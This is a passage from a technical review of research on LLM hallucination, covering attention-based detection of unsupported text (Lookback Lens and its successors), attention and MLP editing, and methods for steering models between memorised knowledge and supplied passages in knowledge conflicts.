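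Chuang (2026), in *Towards Factual and Trustworthy Large Language Models*, gives the example of a summary that says a company's revenue grew when the news article reported a 15% fall. The model never needed to memorise the company's accounts, so there is no stored answer for a truth direction to make more likely. Chuang attributes such errors to attention that doesn't weight the supplied text properly.

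The model could also hallucinate for other reasons, such as misreading the right sentence despite attending closely to it. Attention weights determine only how much a head draws from each token, so Lookback Lens could miss this error if the weights look normal. A head's output also depends on what those tokens contain, so there is no obvious reason for it to be a worse signal than the weights.

### The lookback ratio

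Suppose that the prompt has $N$ tokens and the model has written $t-1$ tokens of its response. For each head, let $A_i$ be the attention weight on token $i$ as the model produces the next token. The lookback ratio compares two averages:

$$\bar{A}_{\text{context}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i \qquad \bar{A}_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i=N+1}^{N+t-1} A_i \qquad \text{LR} = \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{context}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{context}} + \bar{A}_{\text{new}}}$$

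If 100 context tokens share 0.4 of a head's attention and 20 new tokens share the other 0.6, the averages are 0.004 per context token and 0.03 per new token. The ratio is 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.03), or about 0.12. On average, the head gives a new token 7.5 times as much attention as a context token. Equal attention to every token would give a ratio of 0.5.

Because the ratio uses averages, it also depends on length. With the same split of 0.4 and 0.6 but only 5 new tokens, it would be about 0.03. The first token of the response has no new tokens to average over. *LEMON* (2026), which trains a monitor on attention maps, sets the missing average to zero, so the ratio starts at 1. A classifier could therefore pick up differences in prompt or response length as well as in how the model uses the text.

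Llama-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 heads, so each token of the response has 1,024 lookback ratios. The method averages them over a span of text, then uses a logistic-regression probe to predict whether the supplied text supports the span. The probe has one weight $w_h$ for each head, positive for some heads and negative for others. For heads with negative weights, more attention to the context raises the probe's predicted probability of an error. Chuang and colleagues suggest that these heads keep the response consistent with itself. Both groups of heads help the probe make its predictions. When Chuang and colleagues trained it on question answering and tested it on summaries, the 100 heads with the largest weights of either sign gave an AUC of 82.8%, close to the 85.3% for all heads. The 100 most positive heads gave 75.4% and the 100 most negative gave 74.4%.

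### Detecting unsupported text

For training data, Llama-2-7B-Chat summarised 1,000 news articles and answered 2,655 questions from Natural Questions. Each question came with three documents, and only the middle one contained the answer. GPT-4o marked the parts of each response that the provided text did not support. It judged 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers correct. People checked 70 summaries and agreed with its judgement 97% of the time. WACK's open-book tests were an exception to the earlier focus on closed-book questions, but they used only knowledge conflicts, whereas this data contained the model's ordinary errors.

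Chuang and colleagues tested the classifier in two ways. The easier test used spans that GPT-4o had already marked as supported or unsupported. The harder test used a sliding window of eight tokens and counted a window as unsupported if any part of it was unsupported. Only the harder test resembles normal use, where spans aren't marked in advance. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on hidden states from layer 28.

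| Trained on | Tested on | Text | Hidden states, AUC (%) | Lookback Lens, AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Questions | Marked spans | 91.4 | 91.2 |
| Questions | Summaries | Marked spans | 83.6 | 85.3 |
| Summaries | Summaries | Marked spans | 83.3 | 88.8 |
| Summaries | Questions | Marked spans | 84.7 | 82.0 |
| Questions | Questions | Sliding window | 97.3 | 87.1 |
| Questions | Summaries | Sliding window | 57.7 | 66.1 |
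| Summaries | Summaries | Sliding window | 95.2 | 85.3 |
| Summaries | Questions | Sliding window | 58.8 | 66.0 |

On marked spans, neither hidden states nor attention weights are consistently better. With sliding windows, hidden states are 10 points ahead within a task and 7 to 8 points behind on a new one. Chuang and colleagues conclude that the hidden-state classifier overfits. Its within-task score of 97.3% looks suspiciously high, since sliding windows should be harder than marked spans. Neighbouring windows share seven of their eight tokens, so if the two folds split windows rather than whole responses, the test set would contain near-copies of the training data. A classifier with 4,096 inputs could exploit this more easily than one with 1,024.

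Attention weights still do better when the task changes, but their AUC of 66% is of little use on its own, since guessing scores 50%. Replacing hidden states with attention-block outputs made little difference, with AUCs of 56% to 61% on new tasks. Chuang and colleagues didn't test MLP outputs or the outputs of individual heads. Their experiments show that outputs contain a signal of contextual errors, but that a simple classifier trained on them may not work on a new task.

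### Choosing among sampled continuations

Lookback Lens can also reduce errors without editing any internal vector. At each step, all possible next tokens come from the same attention pattern, so the classifier can't choose among single tokens. Instead, the model samples eight continuations of eight tokens each, and the classifier scores each one from its lookback ratios. The method keeps the highest-scoring continuation and repeats the process until the response is complete.

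The next table compares how classifiers perform when used this way with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Lookback Lens was trained only on the news summaries described above. XSum is a different dataset, where the task is to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles.

| Method | XSum, correct (%) | Natural Questions, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 49.0 | 71.2 |
| Hidden states, best layer for each task | 48.9 | 73.9 |
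| Text classifier, same training data | 44.1 | 72.5 |
| Text classifier, 731,000 examples | 59.0 | 74.2 |
| Lookback Lens | 58.6 | 74.2 |

The gain on XSum is impressive because Lookback Lens did about as well as a text classifier trained on roughly 700 times as much data. Sampling alone can't explain the gain, because two other classifiers chose among samples in the same way and did no better than ordinary decoding. But on Natural Questions every classifier helped, and the one based on hidden states came within 0.3 points of Lookback Lens. Part of the gain there may come from sampling, and picking one of the eight continuations at random would show how much.

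Given an XSum article about Beyoncé's earnings, the model with ordinary decoding wrote that she had earned $100m, a figure that does not appear in the article. Lookback Lens scored a continuation with the same figure at only 0.05. The continuation it selected avoided the invented figure but made a smaller error, stating that endorsement deals and a surprise album helped her earn $2.4m in the average city. The article does give that average, but it credits the deals and the album for her place at the top of the list, not for her concert takings.

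As with steering, the right continuation has to be fairly likely already, because choosing among eight samples can't help if none of them is correct. Generating eight continuations for each one kept also makes the method slow.

### Moving the classifier to a larger model

Chuang and colleagues also applied the classifier from the 7-billion-parameter model to the 13-billion-parameter version, which has 1,600 heads. To do this, they ran both models on the same text and fitted a linear regression that predicts the smaller model's 1,024 ratios from the larger model's 1,600. Fitting the regression needs no hallucination labels.

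The transferred classifier raised the larger model's accuracy on XSum from 52.9% to 56.1%, compared with 57.9% for a classifier trained on the larger model's own attention. On Natural Questions, it raised accuracy from 74.0% to 76.4% when its training data also came from Natural Questions. When both the model and the task changed, there was no gain (73.7%).

TruthX's auto-encoder also worked on a closely related model but failed badly on one from a different family. The two versions of Llama-2 are closely related too, so the experiment with them doesn't show that lookback ratios transfer more widely than outputs do. A fair comparison would fit a similar regression between the two models' hidden states, which nobody has done.

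### Was attention the right signal?

*AggTruth* (Matys, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) retrained Lookback Lens on Llama-2-7B-Chat with a different prompt. After training on questions, Lookback Lens again did better than hidden states on summaries, with AUCs of 64% and 68% on two datasets compared with about 63% on both. But after training on summaries, it did worse than hidden states on questions. Its AUC was 52% on both question datasets, barely better than guessing, while hidden states from layer 24 scored 71% and 63%.

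Their own method uses each head's total attention to the supplied passage, leaving out the question, the instructions and the new tokens. With all heads included, it scored 72% and 66% on the same two question sets. The attention weights therefore contained the information, and the ratio seems to have been a poor way to extract it. One reason may be that the ratio depends on length, and answers and summaries tend to differ in length. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) offers another explanation, that the ratio mainly detects attention collapsing onto a few generated tokens, which would make errors without such a collapse harder to find.

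*A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) presents stronger evidence for reading outputs. The researchers gave a separate model a document followed by a sentence that the document either supported or didn't, and trained a linear probe on the residual stream at the final full stop. On news articles, the probe's F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, was 0.97 to 0.99, which is 0.05 to 0.08 higher than Lookback Lens scored. On detecting whether a story ends in a contradiction, such as a bald man going for a haircut, the probe scored 0.75 and Lookback Lens 0.48. If half of the stories contain a contradiction, labelling every one as an error would score 0.67, so Lookback Lens did worse than this baseline and the probe did only moderately better.

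They then estimated which components contributed to the probe's score. For a probe on layer 10 of Gemma-2-9B, MLP outputs in layers 7 to 9 accounted for most of the contribution on all three datasets. Attention heads showed no consistent pattern. If attention were the natural place to look for contextual errors, one would expect the opposite.

But language models wrote both the supported and the unsupported sentences on request. Chuang and colleagues had rejected data of this kind because a classifier might learn to recognise how a sentence was produced. They also argued that attention weights are more informative when the model reads text it wrote itself. The comparison therefore puts Lookback Lens at a disadvantage, and the near-perfect scores on news may partly reflect how GPT-4.1 invents details when asked to.

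Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, avoid invented errors by using RAGTruth, a set of ordinary responses from six models in which people marked the unsupported parts. Their method averages a separate model's hidden states over the response, reduces the result to 512 numbers, and applies logistic regression. AUC ranged from 87.9% to 89.4% across four models used to read the responses. Limiting the classifier's capacity mattered, because training AUC exceeded test AUC by 9 to 20 points without the limit and by about one point with it. The overfitting that Chuang and colleagues saw may therefore come partly from how they trained the hidden-state classifier. These results don't show whether the classifier transfers to new tasks, because the training and test data covered the same three tasks. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025)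 also reports AUCs above 80% on RAGTruth from Llama-2's internal activations.

The best detector may not need a model's internals. *SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 88.0% on RAGTruth's questions for its best probe on the hidden states of Qwen3-4B. The same model scored 93.5% when fine-tuned to judge the text directly, but only 76.1% without fine-tuning. Training a judge is probably better for someone who has thousands of labelled responses and only wants to flag errors. Internal signals are more attractive when labels are scarce or when the aim is to intervene while the model is writing.

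Attention weights seem to add useful information to other signals. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) reports that adding attention features significantly improved F1 in 6 of 12 combinations of dataset and model and never significantly lowered it. Reading the weights is difficult in practice because fast implementations of attention never store the full table. The paper shows that some summary statistics can be computed during the normal calculation with almost no extra computation, while others need a second pass.

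### From reading attention to changing it

Sampling eight continuations and discarding seven is wasteful if the classifier already indicates which heads are misbehaving. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-guided Attention Map Editing*, a different group from the developers of TruthFlow, therefore change the attention itself. Their method, GAME, generates eight tokens normally and scores them with a Lookback Lens classifier. If the score is too low, it generates them again with altered attention. For head $h$, the new weights are

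$$A' = \operatorname{softmax}(s + \eta\,\Delta_h\,b), \qquad b_i = \frac{1}{i}$$

where $s$ contains the head's raw attention scores, $\eta$ is the strength of the edit and $i$ is the token's position. The factor $\Delta_h$ is $+1$ if a higher lookback ratio in that head would raise the classifier's score, $-1$ if it would lower it, and 0 if the effect is very small. Wang and colleagues derive $\Delta_h$ from the gradient of the score. For logistic regression, the sign of that gradient is simply the sign of the head's weight $w_h$, so the direction of each head's edit is the same for every input.

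| Llama-2-7B | XSum, correct (%) | Natural Questions, correct (%) | Seconds per XSum summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 49.0 | 71.2 | – |
| Same bias for every head | 53.9 | 71.7 | – |
| GAME | 59.0 | 73.2 | 2.69 |
| Lookback Lens decoding | 58.3 | 74.2 | 18.93 |

GAME matches the earlier method on XSum, does slightly worse on Natural Questions, and is seven times as fast. Treating heads differently accounts for about half of the gain on XSum, which fits the finding that some heads need to attend *less* to the context. On Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, the gain on XSum was only 1.9 points. The experiments all used the same classifier, which was trained on Llama-2's attention, but heads in the same position in two unrelated models don't necessarily have the same function.

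It is less clear that GAME works by making the model attend more to the document. At $\eta = 2$, the highest strength that still produced sensible text, the bias multiplies the first token's unnormalised weight by $e^2 \approx 7.4$ but the hundredth token's by only 1.02. The edit therefore mostly affects the first few tokens of the prompt, which may be instructions or a start-of-text marker. A bias spread evenly over the whole context reached only 54.3% on XSum. Testing the same edit with the key facts at different places in the document would help explain why the beginning matters so much.

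*COMPASS* (Sahay, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) adjusts attention continuously instead of regenerating text. It replaces the lookback ratio with the log-odds of a head's total attention to the context, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is about −0.41 for the earlier example with $p = 0.4$. A classifier uses recent values from all heads to estimate the risk of hallucination. A feedback controller, like a car's cruise control, turns this risk into a bias $\rho$. The method divides $\rho$ among 16 heads in each of the upper layers and adds each share to that head's raw scores for context tokens.

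Across seven combinations of model and dataset, COMPASS lowered the hallucination rate by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points. For Llama-2-7B on RAGTruth, the reduction was 4.2 points. Sahay and colleagues list Lookback Lens and an edit of random heads among their baselines but give no scores for either, so it's impossible to tell whether COMPASS improves on Lookback Lens or whether its choice of heads matters.

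COMPASS also makes a surprisingly small edit. It caps $\rho$ at 1, so each of the 16 heads in a layer gets a bias of 0.0625 on average. For a head that gives the context 0.4 of its attention, this raises the share only to about 0.415. The abstract describes the selected heads as underusing the context, but the algorithm favours heads that attend to it more than others in the same layer. COMPASS can only increase attention to the context, so unlike GAME it can't use the heads with negative weights in Lookback Lens.

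The two lines of work differ in these ways:

| | Memorised knowledge | Supplied text |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A false statement about something the model may have learned | A statement that the text contradicts or does not support |
| Main signal | Differences between internal vectors for true and false answers | How much each head attends to the text |
| Labels | True and false answers, or right and wrong responses | Supported and unsupported parts of responses |
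| Action | Shift head, attention-block or MLP outputs | Choose among sampled continuations, or change attention scores |
| Intended remedy | Make a memorised answer more likely | Make the response follow the text |

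## What happens when memory and the supplied text disagree?

A *knowledge conflict* occurs when the supplied text and the model's parametric knowledge give different answers. In the earlier example, an outdated article names Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, but the model may remember Pachocki. If it does, an edit that strengthens recall makes the answer true, while one that strengthens the article's influence makes it false. Huang points out that the right answer also depends on how the question is worded, since someone may only want to know what the document says.

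| Article names | Model remembers | Question | Edit that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | Pachocki | Who is chief scientist now? | Towards memory |
| Pachocki | Sutskever | Who is chief scientist now? | Towards the article |
| Sutskever | Pachocki | Who is chief scientist according to the article? | Towards the article |

Most experiments on conflicts fix in advance which source the model should follow, as WACK did with DisentQA. They therefore measure how well an edit controls the model's choice of source, not whether that choice is right.

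### Memory heads and context heads

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, looked for where answers from memory and answers from the prompt conflict inside GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They selected questions about capital cities that the models answered correctly, then put a false statement before each, such as "The capital of France is Rome." The model could then answer "Paris" from memory or "Rome" from the prompt.

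Researchers blocked the last token's attention to one part of the prompt at a time. In cases where GPT-2 XL answered from memory despite a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome, blocking attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, but blocking attention to "France" made it less likely. The model was using the subject of the false statement to recall the true answer, much as in the standard account of fact recall. When the prompt contained both a true and a false statement, GPT-2 XL gave the true answer 97.6% of the time, but it copied that answer from the text instead of recalling it.

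In the middle and later layers, some heads mainly promoted the memorised answer (*memory heads*) and others the answer in the text (*context heads*). To measure a head's role, Jin and colleagues ran the model on the full prompt, then on a prompt with the false answer blanked out. In a third run, on the full prompt again, they held every head at its original output except one, which took its output from the blanked-out prompt. If $a_c$ is the answer in the text and $a_m$ the memorised one, the score of head $h$ is

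$$S_c^{h} = \big[p(a_c) - p(a_m)\big]_{\text{original}} - \big[p(a_c) - p(a_m)\big]_{h\ \text{replaced}}$$

A positive score means the attention head favours the text. To make the model follow the text, PH3 zeroes the outputs of the heads with the most negative scores. To make the model follow its memory instead, PH3 uses a similar score for the memorised answer to choose which heads to remove.

Across eight models, PH3 raised the share of answers from memory from 49.7% to 93.7% by removing context heads, and the share from the text from 50.3% to 88.8% by removing memory heads. It selected the heads using questions about capitals, and the effect of removing them varied on other facts. In GPT-2 XL, removing context heads raised memory answers from 59.2% to 97.9% on capitals, but only from 37.2% to 50.9% on the Country dataset. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that removing heads may damage other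 abilities, but they did not measure this.

### Heads that change sides

An attention head's effect can depend on how the supplied text is written, although the names "memory head" and "context head" suggest fixed roles. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested this by comparing a single false sentence with a coherent paragraph that supports the same falsehood. In a small Gemma model, they identified four heads whose removal, one at a time, raised the probability of the text's answer by 0.11 to 0.18 with the single sentence. With the paragraph, removing two of these heads, again one at a time, lowered that probability by 0.13 and 0.17.

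Removing more heads didn't always help either. With the false paragraph, the probability of the memorised answer was 0.03 at first, 0.12 after removing the best head and 0.24 after removing the top three, but only 0.14 after removing the top ten. Editing an early head can change what a later one does.

Their method, JuICE (short for "Just Run Twice"), takes its edits from an unedited run to avoid this problem. It uses four examples to find a few heads that help in every type of conflict. It runs the model once and saves the outputs $z^{(1)}$ of these heads, then runs it again and adds a scaled copy to each:

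$$z' = z + \beta\, z^{(1)}$$

The factor $\beta$ is positive for heads that should count more and negative for heads that should count less.

Suppose a late head copies "Rome" only because an early head has marked where the answer is. Without the early head, the late one recalls "Paris" instead. Setting both heads to zero removes this recall. With $\beta = -1$, JuICE also cancels the early head, but it subtracts the late head's saved output, "Rome", from its new output, "Paris", so the push towards "Paris" remains. Li, Chen and Tong prove a result of this kind for a simplified two-layer transformer.

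The table gives average accuracy on six sets of facts, where only the true answer counts as correct. Each cell shows accuracy with no false text, then with a false sentence, then with a false paragraph.

| Method | Gemma (%) | Llama-2-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 78.1 / 11.3 / 0.2 | 82.5 / 25.9 / 0.2 |
| PH3 | 61.2 / 41.1 / 42.4 | 80.6 / 82.0 / 54.5 |
| JuICE's heads, edited in one run | 76.7 / 59.4 / 52.7 | 80.2 / 74.4 / 71.1 |
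| JuICE | 79.1 / 75.3 / 73.4 | 82.2 / 82.5 / 83.0 |

When the prompt contains a single false sentence, PH3 does as well as JuICE on Llama-2-7B. The simple division into two types of head therefore seems adequate for prompts like those it was derived from, at least in some models, but it does not hold when the text is longer and more persuasive. JuICE can also steer a model towards the text. It raised Llama-2-7B's average from 34.9% to 66.6% on five datasets where the text's answer was the target.

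### Do MLPs add too much memory?

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, studied errors that a model makes without any planted falsehood. They computed two scores for every token in Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses from RAGTruth.

The external context score belongs to a head. It takes the 10% of passage tokens that the head attends to most, averages their final-layer vectors, and computes the cosine between this average and the final-layer vector of the new token. The parametric knowledge score belongs to an MLP. It applies the logit lens to the residual stream just before and just after the MLP, then measures the distance between the two predictions $q$ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

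$$P^{\ell} = \text{JSD}\big(q(x_{\text{before}}^{\ell})\,\|\,q(x_{\text{after}}^{\ell})\big)$$

In 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, the context score was higher on average for supported responses than for hallucinated ones. In the late MLPs, the knowledge score was higher for hallucinated responses. Sun, Zang and colleagues conclude that these MLPs add too much memorised knowledge, while too little of what *copying heads* read from the passage reaches the answer. (Copying heads are heads whose weights tend to reproduce the tokens they attend to.)

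In 77.5% of the hallucinated cases examined, the model attended to the right part of the document but then lost the information. Lookback Lens could easily miss such errors.

The evidence about heads is stronger than the evidence about MLPs. ReDeEP predicts hallucination from a weighted sum of the MLP scores minus a weighted sum of the head scores. In the version that works token by token, its AUC on RAGTruth was:

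| Scores used | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPs only | 0.695 | 0.721 | 0.610 |
| Heads only | 0.723 | 0.804 | 0.734 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.818 | 0.752 |

Adding the MLP scores to the head scores raises AUC by less than 0.02. The MLP score measures how much a layer changes the prediction, whether or not the change comes from a memorised fact. The score was lower when the model could have answered correctly without the document than when it hallucinated. That makes sense if the text and memory agree and leave the MLPs little to change, but it means that a high score doesn't show that the model is recalling something it knows well.

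In one test, correct responses were less likely after multiplying the outputs of five late MLPs by ten than after doing the same to neighbouring MLPs. This shows that the predictions are sensitive to these layers, but not that their normal outputs supply memorised knowledge.

The mitigation, AARF ("Add Attention Reduce FFN"), acts only on tokens whose hallucination score is above a threshold. On RAGTruth, it multiplies the outputs of the copying heads by 5 and those of the late MLPs by 0.2. GPT-4o compared pairs of answers generated with and without the edit, and Sun, Zang and colleagues conclude that AARF reduces hallucinations "to a certain extent". They didn't test the two changes separately, so weakening the MLPs may contribute little. They also restricted their work to accurate passages, where a bias towards the passage does no harm.

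### Switching off MLP layers

*ParamMute* takes the idea about MLPs further by switching some of them off completely. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built its benchmark, CoFaithfulQA, by first asking Llama-3-8B-Instruct questions several times without a passage and keeping the most frequent answer. GPT-4o and another model then checked whether this answer contradicted an accurate passage. The benchmark therefore contains conflicts in which the model's own memory is wrong, without anyone having to add false answers to the text.

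ParamMute measured the share of neurons with a positive activation in each MLP layer. In a band of middle-to-late layers, this share was higher in unfaithful responses than in faithful ones. ParamMute scales down the MLP outputs of the eight layers with the largest difference, by default to zero. The full method then fine-tunes the model to rely on the supplied passage.

The table gives averages over CoFaithfulQA's six question sets. The last two rows keep the fine-tuning but switch off something else.

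| Version | Gives the passage's answer (%) | Gives the memorised answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 63.4 | 10.9 |
| Suppression only | 68.6 | 6.3 |
| Fine-tuning only | 69.5 | 7.0 |
| Both | 69.5 | 6.2 |
| Attention blocks suppressed instead | 68.4 | 6.8 |
| Random MLP layers suppressed instead | 67.7 | 7.2 |

Suppression alone gives a gain of about 5 points without training. In an already fine-tuned model, it barely raises the share of correct answers and lowers the share of memorised ones by less than one percentage point. Switching off attention blocks or random MLPs instead made the fine-tuned model follow the passage slightly less often, so the eight chosen layers are at least the safest to remove. When Huang, Liu and colleagues suppressed ten layers, the share of answers from the passage dropped sharply.

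### Steering towards either source

SpARE edits the residual stream and can steer the model towards either its memory or the passage, whereas removing MLP outputs can steer it only towards the passage. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) present SpARE in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an internal vector $h$ as a sum of many fixed vectors $f_i$, weighted by non-negative activations $z_i$ that are mostly zero. Ideally, each $f_i$ represents one interpretable feature.

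They collected conflicts in which the model followed the passage and others in which it followed memory. They then kept the small set of features whose activations were most informative about which had happened. Let $z_i^{C}$ be the average activation of a feature typical of following the passage, and $z_i^{M}$ that of a feature typical of following memory, with both set to zero for all other features. To steer towards memory, SpARE computes

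$$h' = h + \alpha \sum_i \big[\max(z_i^{M} - z_i,\, 0) - \min(z_i,\, z_i^{C})\big]\, f_i$$

If a passage feature has an activation of 2 and an average of 3, the edit removes 2. If a memory feature has an activation of 1 and an average of 4, the edit adds 3. The two limits prevent the edit from removing more of a feature than is there or raising one above its average. Swapping $C$ and $M$ steers the model towards the passage instead.

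*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* compares these methods with a much simpler one, which adds a single vector to the residual stream at one layer and one token. The vector is the average state for questions without a passage minus the average for the same questions with a conflicting passage. The table below shows results on NQ-Swap, where the passages replace the right answer with a different name. The first figure in each cell is the share of answers that come from memory when steering towards memory, and the second is the share that come from the passage when steering towards the passage.

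| Method | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Gemma-2-9B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 33.7 / 49.4 | 32.8 / 52.6 |
| PH3 | 48.3 / 52.4 | 61.5 / 54.3 |
| JuICE | 53.4 / 54.5 | 78.4 / 66.9 |
| SpARE | 58.7 / 52.7 | 77.3 / 68.3 |
| Single vector | 56.8 / 55.5 | 80.9 / 65.4 |

The single vector does about as well as JuICE and SpARE, though small differences mean little because its developers ran the comparison. The result suggests that one can control which source a model uses without knowing what each head or MLP does. It also makes a successful edit weaker evidence of what the edited component does. All these methods gained only 3 to 6 points when steering Llama-3.1-8B towards the passage.

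### What the edits do to answers that need memory

A system that retrieves documents will sometimes find nothing useful, and then the model needs its memory. ParamMute's fine-tuning makes this harder by design. For a question $q$, passage $c$ and right answer $y$, one of its two loss terms is

$$L = \max\big(0,\; \gamma - \log p(y \mid q, c) + \log p(y \mid q)\big)$$

Training can reduce this loss by making $y$ more likely with the passage or less likely without it. After training, the right answer was very unlikely without the passage. Huang, Liu and colleagues present this as evidence that the model now relies on the passage, but it is a disadvantage for a user who asks the same question without one. The model had usually been wrong about these questions before training, so the result doesn't show how much the method damages facts that the model knew.

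The experiments with the single vector address that directly. The researchers used questions that the model answered correctly without a passage, then steered it with no conflicting text in the prompt and measured the share it still got right:

| Dataset | Steered towards memory (%) | Steered towards the passage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 98.0 | 85.5 |
| MacNoise | 80.8 | 86.7 |
| MemoTrap | 84.2 | 91.1 |
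| CounterFact | 88.8 | 91.7 |

The unedited model scores 100% by selection, so any change could only lower the score. But even steering "towards memory" spoiled between 2% and 19% of the answers that came from memory, and on three of the four datasets it did more damage than steering towards the passage. The vector helps the model choose between two conflicting answers, and when only one answer is available, it mostly disrupts the output. Such an edit should therefore run only when a detector finds a conflict. Zhao and colleagues' probes suggest this is feasible, since they could distinguish conflicting passages from agreeing ones, most accurately in the middle layers.

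### Can one edit serve both aims?

SPACE, a 2025 method covered in Huang's review, fits probes for truthfulness and faithfulness jointly and aims to reduce both kinds of hallucination with one intervention. This is geometrically possible even if the two directions partly oppose each other. For example, if truth lies along $(1, 0)$ and faithfulness along $(-0.5, 0.87)$, adding their sum, $(0.5, 0.87)$, to a vector still moves it by about 0.5 in each direction.

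This can help when the passage is accurate, or when some errors involve recall and others involve reading. But the model has to name one person as chief scientist. If the article is out of date, the faithful answer is "Sutskever" and the true answer is "Pachocki", and no edit can make both the more probable answer. Average scores on separate tests of truthfulness and faithfulness could improve without revealing this conflict, because neither test needs to contain such a case.

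Another option is to let the model decline. Contrastive Decoding with Abstention, also in Huang's review, runs the model with a prompt that uses only memory, one that includes the passage and one that tells it to abstain. It then mixes their next-token scores:

$$s = w_m\, s_m + w_c\, s_c + (1 - w_m - w_c)\, s_{\text{abstain}}$$

If memory has a weight of 0.2 and the passage has a weight of 0.3, the remaining 0.5 goes to abstaining. But the weights come from the model's confidence, and a model can be confident in an outdated fact.

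### No internal direction identifies the right source

Suppose the article naming Sutskever has no date and the model's memorised answer is Pachocki. The article may be old, or Sutskever may have returned to the job after the model's training ended. The prompt and weights are the same in both cases, so every internal vector is too. A probe therefore can't distinguish the cases, and a fixed steering rule can't be right in both.

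Internal vectors may still carry weaker evidence, such as how well the model has learned a fact or whether the passage reads like satire. A probe could use this to choose the right source more often than chance. But a passage's effect on the model is a poor guide to its reliability. In Li, Chen and Tong's experiments, coherent false paragraphs misled the models more than single false sentences did. On NQ-Swap, Llama-3.1-8B also followed the text more often when given more conflicting contexts, 49% of the time with one and 74% with eight. As Huang notes, several retrieved passages may all derive from one article, and then the repetition adds no evidence.

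The single steering vector seems to encode almost nothing about reliability. Another version came from contrasting questions without text and questions with irrelevant text, where nothing conflicts. On ParaConflict, it raised memory answers from 16% to 74%, compared with 87% for the original vector. Much of the original vector therefore seems to represent whether the prompt contains a passage.

The results on retrieval tasks fit this reading. Steering towards the text raised scores by 5 to 20 points across four models on RGB, where the documents are deliberately counterfactual and the task is to follow them. It raised scores by only 1 to 3 points on CRAG, where documents can be stale, noisy or only partly relevant.

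The most direct remedy is to tell the model in the prompt where each statement came from. Astute RAG, another method in Huang's review, labels each statement as retrieved or generated from the model's memory, groups the statements that agree, and has the model resolve the differences with the labels visible. Compared with the same method without labels, accuracy was 2.1 points higher on Natural Questions, 0.7 lower on TriviaQA and 0.6 higher overall. Even with the labels, the model has to work out which source to trust.

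Dates could be more useful for a question about an office-holder. If the article is newer than the model's training data, the system has good reason to prefer it. If the article is older, its date isn't enough to decide which source to prefer, because the weights don't record when a remembered fact was true. A system could use the article's date and the wording of the question to choose the sign of the steering vector. The vector would then only have to shift the model toward the article or toward its memory, which the experiments show it can do.

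Huang proposes testing whether a system chooses well between memory and the supplied text by pairing the same question with a verified update, a plausible false update, a passage with too little evidence, and an instruction to answer according to a counterfactual document. The score would count how often the model changes its answer when it should and when it shouldn't. An edit that merely makes the model more likely to follow the supplied text would do well on the verified updates but badly on the false ones.
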